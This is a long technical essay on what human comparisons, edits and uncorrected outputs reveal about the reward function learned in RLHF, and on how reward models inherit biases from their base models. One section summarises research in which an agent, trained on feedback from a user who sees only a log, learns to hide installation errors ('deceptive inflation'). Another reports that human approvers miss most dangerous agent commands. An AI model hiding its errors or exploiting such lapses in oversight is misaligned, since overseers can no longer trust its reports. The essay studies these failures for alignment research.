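A comparison takes little effort, and its options are explicit. Under the Bradley–Terry assumptions, unlimited comparisons would reveal the gap in U between any two outputs linked by a chain of comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code. These data don't show whether a given poem is better than a given program.

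Suppose people compare two formal emails, A and B, and two chatty ones, C and D. A beats B 73% of the time and C beats D 88% of the time, so A leads B by 1 point and C leads D by 2. We can set U(B) to 0, which makes U(A) equal to 1. But U(D) could be any number m, with U(C) equal to m + 2. If m is −5, both formal emails are better than both chatty ones, and if m is 5, both are worse. More comparisons of A with B or C with D would not help determine m, but enough comparisons of B with D would. In general, if the outputs fall into G unlinked groups, G − 1 such offsets are unknown.

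Replies to different prompts also form unlinked groups, unless people compare replies across prompts. This matters for an agent with limited time that has to decide which of two tasks to do well, but not for a system that only chooses a reply to the prompt it receives. A trained reward model will give scores for both tasks, but the gap between them comes from how the network extrapolates, not from anyone's preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by measures such as how well it predicts new comparisons, and not treating its raw scores as absolute values.

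Edits also produce linked groups, because each edit connects a draft to its revision. A reply belongs to no group if the base model never produces it and nobody writes it when editing.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues for asking people to compare replies to different prompts, because such replies tend to differ more in quality, which makes the judgements more reliable. These comparisons would also link the groups, although it is unclear what someone means when they prefer a poem written for one person to a program written for another.

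### Summed reward or regret

When a task has several steps, the information in a comparison depends on how people judge what they see. Most methods assume that people add up the rewards within each clip of behaviour. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge by regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones:

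regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)], summed over the steps in the clip

V*(s) is the value of acting optimally from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then acting optimally. In one example, a car is speeding towards a wall but has not yet hit it, and another car escapes a crash with a scrape. Summed reward ranks the car heading for the wall higher, because only the scrape has been penalised so far, while regret ranks the car that escapes higher.

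Knox and colleagues taught 50 people the rewards in a delivery game and collected 1,812 comparisons of short clips. On comparisons held back for testing, the average log loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for random guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people actually made. The regret model described people's choices better than the summed-reward model, but left much of their behaviour unexplained.

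If people judge by regret, comparisons reveal less about the reward than the earlier table of data sources suggests. In the two-state example, comparing step a with step b separates the original rewards from the shaped ones only if people judge by summed reward. Someone who judged by regret would prefer step a 62% of the time under both sets of rewards. This is because regret is the difference between V* and Q*, which both include what happens after the step, and potential shaping does not change that difference. Even unlimited regret-based comparisons would therefore leave all potential shaping undetermined, as soft-optimal demonstrations do.

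Regret has an advantage over summed reward when developers only want to find the best policy for the same environment. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine which policies are optimal there, while comparisons based on summed reward may not. For example, an agent might lose 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal. Adding 2 points to every step would not change how clips of equal length compare by summed reward. But the agent would then gain 1 point per step, so its best policy would be never to reach the goal.

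Developers may also assume the wrong rule. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the learning method assumes they judge by summed reward. The method then learns the negative of regret and treats it as a reward. In the two-state example, this reward is 0 for a, −0.5 for b and 0 for the action in t. Like log π, it leads to the right choice in the original environment but the wrong one if a ends the episode at once.

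Small errors in the learned reward can mislead the agent even when the environment stays the same. With an exact fit, the best action in every state scores 0. If errors raise the scores along a loop of states, the agent can gain by circling forever instead of finishing. In tests on 90 small grid worlds, the researchers shifted the scores so that the best action in each state scored exactly 0. The agent then did as well as one that took the highest-scoring action in each state.

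For a language model that writes one reply and stops, the two rules make almost no difference. They can differ in a conversation, where a clarifying question may have little value in itself but lead to a better answer. Knox and colleagues point out that developers usually train a model to maximise the score of its current turn and ignore later ones. This makes sense if people judge by regret, because their judgement of a turn already includes what it leads to, but it is arbitrary if they judge each turn by its immediate reward. In the paper's 2023 preprint, Knox and colleagues concede that regret does not describe everyone's preferences.

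The rule people follow also depends on how researchers ask. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people the regret or summed reward of each clip, or trained them to judge by one of these. Both methods brought people's choices close to the intended rule. Rewording the question had an effect only for some rules and settings. For one of the rules, the training failed to carry over to a new task, perhaps because the exercise was tiring.

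Developers can therefore make their assumption about choices more accurate by changing the instructions, without first learning more about U. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people overrode their own judgement because they believed their answers would shape a learning system. Someone who knows their edits will train the next model may likewise change more of a draft than they would for their own use.

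## What the absence of a correction implies

A log of corrections also contains outputs that nobody corrected, and these often far outnumber the corrected ones. What each uncorrected output implies about U depends on why the person did nothing. Let y be the output and z any alternative the person considered.

| Reason for silence | Constraint on U |
|---|---|
| The person approves of the output | U(z) ≤ U(y) |
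| They see a flaw but don't think it worth fixing | U(z) − U(y) ≤ effort of turning y into z |
| They read the output but miss the flaw | The same limit, applied to how good y seemed to them |
| Nobody read the output | None |

Developers usually can't tell which reason applies. Even if they know that the person read carefully and missed nothing, they can conclude only that no correction was worth more than the effort of making it, which is also true when the person approves. In the earlier edit-cost model, if changing a word takes 1 point of effort and a personal greeting takes 7 words, an unedited email shows that the personal greeting is at most 7 points better, so the person may still want it. If a button could replace the greeting for 1 point of effort, the limit would fall to 1 point. The absence of a correction therefore tells developers more when corrections are easy.

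### How often people miss flaws

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing permission requests with an automated check. In real use, people approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes. Most of the permission requests are probably harmless, but people may also read plans more carefully.

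Expertise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest.

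Reading a draft catches many errors. According to *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions can be especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice that something is missing. An unedited draft is therefore better evidence that the reader accepts what it contains than that they accept what it leaves out.

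### Worst-case bounds

Manski's 1989 bounds apply directly to outputs that nobody read. In his example, as Molinari recounts it, a researcher wants to know what share of homeless people will have a home six months later, but can find only some of them again. For outputs, let A mean that the person would leave the output alone after reading it carefully. Such an output is acceptable, though it may have flaws not worth fixing. Then:

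P(A) = P(A | read)·P(read) + P(A | unread)·P(unread)

If developers know which outputs people read, and readers miss nothing, the data supply every term except P(A | unread). That term could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in these two values gives the bounds:

P(A | read)·P(read) ≤ P(A) ≤ P(A | read)·P(read) + P(unread)

Suppose people read 40 of 100 outputs, correct 10 and leave 30 alone. The 60 unread outputs could all be unacceptable or all be acceptable, so the sharp bounds on the acceptable share are 30% and 90%.

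Without a record of which outputs people read, the 10 corrections are the only firm evidence. All 90 uncorrected outputs could be unread and unacceptable, so the acceptable share lies between 0% and 90%. The table shows how further assumptions would narrow this range.

| Assumptions without a reading record | Acceptable share |
|---|---|
| None about reading | 0% to 90% |
| People read at least half of the outputs | 40% to 90% |
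| They also read unacceptable outputs at least half as often as acceptable ones | 67% to 90% |
| They read at least half, independently of quality | 80% to 90% |

If people read at least 50 of 100 outputs and corrected 10, they read at least 40 and left them alone, so at least 40% of the outputs are acceptable. This lower limit rises to 80% if whether people read an output is independent of its quality. In that case, people who read a share q of the outputs find the same share of the unacceptable ones, so 10 corrections imply 10/q unacceptable outputs. That is 20 if q is 0.5 and 10 if q is 1.

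Independence fails when bad outputs look good. Suppose that 40 of the 100 outputs are unacceptable, but 30 of these are so polished that nobody reads them. People read and correct the other 10, and they also read 40 of the 60 acceptable outputs. They have read half of the outputs and made 10 corrections, as in the last row of the table, but the acceptable share is 60%.

The assumption about how much people read can also fail. In the original example they read only 40 outputs, so even with independence the acceptable share would be 75%, outside the range of 80% to 90%. The record of corrections would be the same whether or not the assumption held. Molinari notes that, in general, assuming the missing cases resemble the observed ones yields a single answer, but the data cannot refute that assumption.

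Missed flaws widen the bounds further. If readers catch at least half of the unacceptable outputs they read, up to 10 of the 30 they left alone could be unacceptable, and the range with a reading record widens from 30%–90% to 20%–90%. If they catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, all 40 outputs they read could be unacceptable, and the range returns to 0%–90%, the same as without a reading record.

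This method works for a share because a share must lie between 0 and 1. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that it fails for unbounded outcomes. Developers therefore can't use it to bound the average of U, since a single unread email could do any amount of harm. Molinari's formulas would still let them bound the median if people read and scored more than half of the outputs.

### Who reads what

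In real logs, whether a user reads a draft may depend on the draft's quality. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 126 health professionals at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used AI to draft documents at least weekly. These 56 said they checked an average of 70% of drafts line by line, and 64% of them had encountered an error that could have affected a patient's care. Users who trusted the tools more checked less (rank correlation −0.31). This correlation compares different people, so it doesn't show that any one person skips their worst drafts. But if users who trust the tools more also get better or worse drafts than others, for example because they use AI for harder documents, reading and quality are no longer independent.

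Some users set their coding agent to act without asking for approval. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on Anthropic's research, new Claude Code users approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give the agent more freedom. An automatic approval shows at most that the user was willing to take the risk.

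Silence can also be mistaken for rejection. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined how 75 health professionals in New York used AI drafts of replies to patients. They used only 19.4% of the drafts, but the system wrote one for every message, including the 80% that received no reply. Many drafts may have gone unused because the message needed no answer rather than because the draft was poor.

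The people who give feedback may also differ from those who don't. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, consider a system whose users write the prompts and judge the replies. Medical experts ask specialised questions, receive replies full of jargon, and tend to like them. A developer who pooled all the judgements might conclude that everyone likes jargon, even though other users had rarely seen any.

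Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give conditions that would rule out this mistake. No unrecorded factor may influence both which replies people see and which they prefer, and every combination of prompt and replies must have some chance of appearing. If developers record expertise, the conditions need to hold only within each expertise group. The same reasoning applies to missing corrections. Within each group, whether people read an output must not depend on its quality, and every kind of output must have some chance of being read. If no expert ever reads the routine letters, the absence of expert corrections to them is uninformative, however many letters there are.

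### Counting silence as approval

Some training methods treat the absence of a correction as approval. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), a language model classifies each user message as positive or negative feedback on the system's last action, and one version adds a neutral class. The model's instructions list simply moving on to the next stage as a sign of positive feedback, but also tell it to lean towards negative when a message sounds neutral. Moving on is reasonable evidence of approval if the next stage would fail without a good result from the last one, but weaker evidence if the user could continue without checking that result.

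MEReQ learns from the periods between the expert's takeovers as well as from the takeovers. Chen and colleagues label a fixed share of steps from the start of each uninterrupted period as "good-enough" and add them to the steps the expert controlled. They leave out the end of the period, when the expert may already have been dissatisfied.

The added steps come from the policy that the expert is supervising, so they pull the fitted correction towards zero. In the earlier lane example, right-lane shares of 60% for the person and 30% for the policy gave a weight of 1.25. Suppose there are three good-enough steps for every takeover step, and the car spends 30% of the good-enough steps in the right lane. The average right-lane share across both kinds of step is then 37.5%, and the weight falls to 0.34. This smaller weight is justified if the person was content during the good-enough steps, but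 it understates their preference for the right lane if they were only slow to react.

In Chen and colleagues' simulated bottle task, adding these steps reduced the number of expert steps needed to bring takeovers below 5% from 3,338 to 2,342. On the simulated highway, the number rose from 1,990 to 2,252. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, though the added steps made training more stable. Chen and colleagues call the approach a heuristic and plan to look for more principled ones.

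The simulated experts followed fixed rules, which determined what their silence meant. On the highway, the expert compared its own policy with the learner's at every step and took over after two large mismatches in a row. Its silence therefore indicated rough agreement, which we can't assume of a bored human supervisor. In the bottle task, the expert could not take over during the first 20 of 100 steps, however high the arm was, so its silence during those steps carried no information. MEReQ could still count many of those steps as good enough.

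Inattention can also end training too early, because takeovers would fall below MEReQ's threshold if the supervisor simply stopped watching.

A less drastic approach is to treat silence as weak evidence. Jeon and colleagues suggest learning from the kind of feedback a person chooses as well as from its content, since someone who turns a robot off has also decided not to correct it. Doing nothing can be one more option. If people never correct acceptable outputs and always fix the flaws they notice, then:

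P(silence | unacceptable) = 1 − P(read)·P(notice | read)

If an output goes uncorrected, the odds that it is acceptable rise by a factor of 1/p, where p is the probability that a flawed output would go uncorrected. Anthropic's testers missed the dangerous command 86.4% of the time, so an approval from one of them would multiply the odds of safety by about 1.16. If a command was equally likely to be safe or dangerous beforehand, approval would raise the chance that it was safe from 50% to 54%, whereas counting approval as proof would raise it to 100%. The calculation requires knowing how often people read outputs and notice flaws. The log doesn't contain these rates, and they may vary with the kind of flaw.

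### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

Careful readers can still misjudge an output if they don't see all of its effects. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a person who compares two runs of an agent but sees only part of each. The person forms a belief about what happened in each run, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that they choose one over the other, based on the runs' expected values under that belief. Standard training treats the person as having seen everything, so the learned reward reflects how good each run looks to them instead of how good it is.

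For any policy, these two averages are related as follows:

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

Suppose training replaces the truly best policy with the one that looks best. Apparent value rises and true value falls, so the difference between them grows. Overestimates must therefore have grown, underestimates must have shrunk, or both. Lang and colleagues use "deceptive inflation" for an increase in overestimates and "overjustification" for a decrease in underestimates that also reduces true value. They prove that at least one of the two occurs whenever the policies differ in this way and the same events always look the same to the person. Neither definition requires the agent to intend to deceive.

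In one example of deceptive inflation, an agent can install software normally, install it with error messages hidden, or skip the installation. The user sees only a log. An empty log could mean that the agent skipped the installation, or that the installation failed and the agent hid the error.

Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6 points, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 and skipping the installation 0. A user who sees an empty log thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, and so values the run at −1.

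| Action | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −1 |

Training on this user's comparisons would teach the agent to hide errors. The user would prefer a log that shows errors to an empty one only if they believed that more than 80% of empty logs concealed a failure.

Too much suspicion causes overjustification. In another example from Lang and colleagues, a successful installation normally produces no message, but the agent can print a long log that the user would rather not read. If the user assumes that silence means the agent skipped the task, training favours the long log, even though succeeding silently would be better.

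Developers could try to correct for this by modelling what the user believes. Lang and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons would then point-identify the total reward of each run, up to a constant, unless some change to the reward function would alter those totals without altering the user's expected value for anything they might see. Unlike potential shaping, such a change can alter which policy is best in the same environment.

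The example with hidden errors has this ambiguity. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent hid errors, so the user's comparisons determine only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by the user's beliefs. If the user thinks the two are equally likely, a value of 6 for both fits the same comparisons as 0 for success without hiding errors and 12 for success with hiding them. Under the second pair of values, the agent should hide errors. The example with the long log does not have this ambiguity. There, each run's total must be the sum of the rewards for its states, and any change to those rewards would change at least one of the user's expectations.

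Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four versions of these examples with a simulated user whose beliefs they knew. Standard training failed in all four. Modelling the beliefs led to the best policy in three, although in one of those the theory did not guarantee this and they attributed the success to luck. They also prove that, where there is no ambiguity, a small error in the model of the user's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. Even an approximate model may be difficult to get, because people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex environment. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the features that matter to them.

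## Evidence that pretraining fills in what the corrections leave open

Suppose that in every pair of replies they compared, people preferred the one that was both warmer and more detailed. A reward for warmth would explain all their choices, and so would a reward for detail or any mixture of the two. These rewards would score a warm but vague reply differently, yet training produces only one of them. Which one may depend on the model that developers start from.

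Developers usually build a reward model from a language model. They replace its last layer, which outputs next-token probabilities, with one that outputs a single score, then train the network to fit people's comparisons. The network starts with everything the language model learned in pretraining. If it already represents warmth more distinctly than detail, it may learn to reward warmth rather than detail.

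If pretraining fills in what the corrections leave open, reward models built from different base models but trained on the same comparisons should agree about replies like the ones people compared and disagree about other replies. Their disagreements should also match differences in how the base models behave.

### Rewards that fit the comparisons but fail elsewhere

Comparisons can leave much open even without a pretrained model. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, simulated three robot tasks with known rewards. For each task, they generated 52,326 comparisons, fitted a small neural network to them, and trained a robot on the fitted reward.

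| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, trained on the true reward | Success, trained on the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 83% | 10% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 99% | 60% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 97% | 1% |

In most of the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it forward also brought it closer to the mouth. The fitted reward favoured forward movement, which encouraged the robot to carry the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. This behaviour also earned a higher reward than correct feeding, so the robot had learned the fitted reward well, and the reward itself was wrong.

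In the reaching task, the network's inputs included irrelevant measurements such as the speed of the robot's joints. When Tien and colleagues removed them, the robot did far better and the network's accuracy on new comparisons rose slightly. The comparisons therefore contained some evidence against the wrong reward, and unlimited comparisons might have ruled it out. With finitely many, a reward that fits almost as well as the true one is hard to distinguish from a reward in the identified set.

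### Equally accurate models that choose different replies

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much the base model contributes. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model that differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same data with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

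The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on new pairs from the same source. At the largest size, their average accuracy was 71.4% for summaries of online posts and 69.2% for an assistant's replies, with standard deviations below one percentage point. Each model then chose the best of 16 outputs sampled from a separate language model. The table shows how often two reward models chose the same output.

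| Task and number of parameters | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 70% | 45% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 65% | 39% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 57% | 40% |
| Replies, 220 million | 62% | 41% |
| Replies, 770 million | 58% | 41% |
| Replies, 3 billion | 55% | 44% |

Models with different pretraining seeds chose different outputs more than half the time in every row. Two models choosing at random would agree only 6% of the time, so the models did learn a lot in common from the comparisons.

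Similar accuracy is weak evidence that the reward models agreed about familiar pairs. Two models that are each right 70% of the time could disagree on as many as 60% of pairs. Even when choosing between only two sampled outputs, models with different pretraining seeds agreed 78% to 81% of the time, compared with 86% to 90% for models with the same seed. Disagreement also grew when Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy on one of the reward models, especially with a weak KL penalty, because the policy's outputs moved further from the ones people had compared.

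### Love and freedom

Differences between seeds are random, so they can't show whether a reward model inherits the particular tendencies of its base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, Google's open models.

Exhaustive token search scores every token in a reward model's vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier study that used this method, a Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

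Christian and colleagues measured such differences across many words, using two word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. The Big Two list covers agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "ability"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("family", "friendship"). The Moral Foundations Dictionary covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The researchers ranked the words' scores in ten leading reward models, using 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing instead of the best.

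When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. The averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 5 communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

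The results for moral words were less consistent. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than Gemma-based models did, both as the best thing and as the worst. A gap caused by different values should have reversed between the two questions, as it did for care words. Part of the authority gap may therefore reflect how readily each model gives certain words as answers to any question.

The ten models also differed in developer, training data and size. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the six Llama-based models had more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore needed other evidence that the base model was responsible.

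### Tracing the difference to log probabilities

Christian and colleagues next tested the language models themselves, using Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). They ranked 82 nouns from the Big Two list by the log probability each model assigned to them as answers. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern again reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. This held for both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions straight from pretraining.

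They also treated the difference between the two models as an implicit reward, log(π/π0), as in direct preference optimisation. With Gemma as π0 and Llama as π, this is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, even though nobody trained one from the other. But the ratio can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever produce, so Christian and colleagues weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

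score = ½(π0 + π) · log(π/π0)

If a token's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, its score is 0.4 × ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 0.44. If it rises from one in a billion to one in a million, the logarithm is 6.9, but the score is close to zero because the probability barely changes. As a check, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and those ten words had the highest scores.

For the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" scored highest among more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size. These comparisons support the last part of the prediction, because the reward models differed in the same direction as the language models they were built on. They don't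 show which feature of the base model is responsible, because Llama and Gemma differ in design as well as in training text.

### How far more data removed the difference

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings so that only the starting model differed. They trained one pair on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, and others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from the Unified Feedback dataset.

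In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start. It narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, though it had not closed.

New comparisons might still have had an effect. The run went through the data twice, using 16 comparisons per step, so the first pass ended around step 4,800 of about 9,600. For most of the period without further narrowing, the models were therefore training on comparisons they had already seen.

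The source of the comparisons made little difference to the gap between Llama and Gemma, but training on more comparisons reduced it. Christian and colleagues estimate that mitigating it takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. So at least part of the gap came from having too few comparisons, rather than from a limit on what unlimited comparisons could establish.

Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen models favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones. Their gap with the Llama-based models didn't narrow during the Skywork run, and it remained after training on 106,000 comparisons from the other dataset. A large gap between Llama and Gemma also remained in two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. But their developers had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its tendencies too.

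### Evidence from other recent models

The base also affects traits other than a preference for certain words. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared reward models trained with the same procedure on different bases. They selected questions that each model could answer correctly, then added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model favoured the user's wrong answer 31% of the time, against 24% for a Qwen-based model of the same size. A different developer's reward model, also built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, did so 58% of the time. On this measure, the training procedure and data mattered more than the choice between Llama and Qwen.

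Fein and colleagues also cite a finding that reward models rank text from their own base model's family slightly higher. In the terms of the separation argument, some of log π0 seems to be included in the reward, although nobody chose to give it any weight.

The base model also has lasting effects on policies. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked models what someone would say about a friend's disappointing cake, and estimated how heavily each model weighted being informative against being kind. They trained Llama and Qwen on each of two preference datasets, using both direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Qwen put more weight on being informative than Llama did in every combination of dataset and method. One dataset raised that weight more than the other for both models, but neither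 made the models converge. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training.

This is weaker evidence about rewards than the reward model results, because two base models trained on identical rewards with a KL penalty still end up with different policies.

Two papers from October 2026 examine what models learn from feedback that contains little or no information about the behaviour being tested. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* reports that when reward models built on Llama and Qwen were trained on 1,000 comparisons that favoured harmful answers, this preference spread to general questions unlike the training data. A harmless preference about politeness, learned in the same number of steps, did not spread. The amount of data and training was the same, so the difference probably reflects connections the networks had already formed between one kind of harm and another.

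*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) assigns rewards at random. Two saved versions of a language model learned from the same sampled answers and rewards, with 16 runs each. The best runs reached 57% accuracy for one version and 14% for the other. Random rewards can't indicate which answers are right, so the improvement had to come from what the model already contained. The experiment measured ability, not preferences, but it shows how much a starting model can contribute when the feedback is uninformative.

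None of these studies trained reward models on the largest current language models.

### Rival explanations

**Too little data.** Tien and colleagues had enough data for situations like those in training, since their fitted rewards predicted new comparisons well, but they lacked data from other situations, such as a spoon behind the head. For language models, the best test is to add comparisons and see whether the gap between models closes, as Christian and colleagues did. Their results suggest that too little data explains much of the gap between Llama and Gemma. The gap with Qwen is harder to explain this way, but a larger dataset might still close it.

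**Optimisation noise**, which comes from random choices in training, makes reward models differ even when they share a base. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) repeated fine-tuning with three seeds, and some measures of bias were near zero with one seed and much higher with another. Eisenstein and colleagues guard against this problem best, because they compare differences between bases with differences between runs from one base. Noise in fine-tuning explains why their models disagreed 30% to 45% of the time when they shared a pretraining seed, but not why the rate rose to between 55% and 61% when the pretraining seeds differed. Christian and colleagues fixed the seeds in their training runs, so those runs don't measure noise, but their comparison of log probabilities avoids the problem because it involves no reward training.

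A network that is too small might miss the right reward even if the data determine it, but making the network larger doesn't always help. When Eisenstein and colleagues increased the number of parameters almost fourteenfold, agreement between models with different pretraining seeds fell slightly for summaries and rose slightly for replies. Larger networks didn't reliably help Tien and colleagues' robots either, although an extra input stating whether the robot had scratched the itch did help with scratching. Capacity does matter for some errors. Fein and colleagues found that a Qwen-based model with 0.6 billion parameters favoured users' wrong answers 43% of the time, compared with 24% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

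### Why an ensemble understates the uncertainty

Developers often train several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. But an ensemble contains only the few rewards that training happened to reach, not the whole identified set. In the earlier example of a + b = 10, b could be anything from 6 to 10, but five analysts who all guessed that a was close to 3 might report values of b from 6.9 to 7.1. They would agree because they shared a guess, so their agreement wouldn't measure how well the data determine b.

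Reward models with the same base fill in what the corrections leave open in similar ways. Eisenstein and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter reward model choose the best of 64 summaries. The model scored its choices an average of 2.21 points higher than random summaries. The average improvement was 1.96 points when scored by other models with the same pretraining seed, and 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining seeds. A developer who checked the scores only against models with the same base would find an exaggeration of 0.25 points, less than half of the 0.53 points found using models with different bases.

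Ensembles with different pretraining seeds also gave better results when used to pick the best of 64 summaries by average score. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary above an ordinary one 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretraining seed and 85.3% for single models.

Even the more varied ensembles made errors that all their members shared. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant replies contained lists. A policy trained on the ensemble's average score used lists in about half of its replies. Policies trained to summarise posts produced summaries twice as long as before. The ensemble members agreed about these outputs, so measuring their disagreement didn't reveal the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well for close decisions among familiar outputs, but that all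 the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction when outputs are far from the training data.

An ensemble can also exaggerate uncertainty. Because the constant for each prompt is undetermined, two reward models may give the same reply very different scores and still agree on every choice. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a training term that kept the scores for each pair centred near zero.

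In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models from one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with the same data and settings, and found that the models' scores for the same answer varied widely. They then trained policies with a stronger penalty for changes where the ten models' scores differed. The share of policies that ended up worse than the starting policy, as scored by a reward model built on Llama, fell from 29% to 5%.

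The method clearly reduces the harm from optimisation noise. But Banerjee and colleagues' theory assumes that each score equals the true reward plus a random error that averages to zero. An error that all ten models inherit from Gemma would neither average out nor make them disagree.

Combining reward models built on Llama, Gemma and Qwen would reveal more of the uncertainty, but only among rewards that ordinary training tends to find. To learn how far apart the rewards that fit the comparisons can be, developers would have to search for the ones that disagree the most.

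## Computing bounds and deciding with them

Developers can use optimisation to find how far apart the rewards that fit the corrections can be. They write each correction as a constraint on U, pick a question about U, and compute the lowest and highest answers that the constraints allow. If both answers lead to the same decision, the remaining ambiguity doesn't matter. Otherwise, the developers need a rule for deciding without knowing the answer.

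### An example with one unknown weight

Suppose that a person judges summaries only by accuracy and brevity, and that U is a weighted sum of the two. The scale of U is arbitrary, so we can give accuracy a weight of 1 and brevity an unknown weight w. In one edit, the person accepts 2 units less brevity to gain 1 unit of accuracy. In another, they give up 1 unit of accuracy to gain 4 units of brevity. If neither edit made the summary worse by the person's own standards, then:

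1 − 2w ≥ 0, so w is at most 0.5

−1 + 4w ≥ 0, so w is at least 0.25

The developers are considering two changes to the model's summaries. Adding dates would gain 1 unit of accuracy and lose 1 unit of brevity, for a net value of 1 − w. This lies between 0.5 and 0.75, so the person would benefit whatever their exact weight. Adding caveats would gain 1 unit of accuracy and lose 3 units of brevity, for a net value of 1 − 3w. This lies between −0.5 and 0.25, so we can't tell from the edits whether caveats would help.

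We could learn more from the edits if we knew how much effort they took. If the person counted the effort of each edit as a loss of 0.2 points, each edit must have improved the summary by at least that much. The weight would then lie between 0.3 and 0.4, and the value of caveats between −0.2 and 0.1.

Judging each change by its own interval can be misleading. Suppose cutting background material would gain 3 units of brevity and lose 0.9 units of accuracy. This change is worth 3w − 0.9, which lies between −0.15 and 0.6, so it is undecided too. But cutting background and adding caveats together is worth exactly 0.1, because their effects on brevity cancel. Developers who reject every change that might do harm would miss this improvement unless they also checked combinations.

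### Linear programs for larger problems

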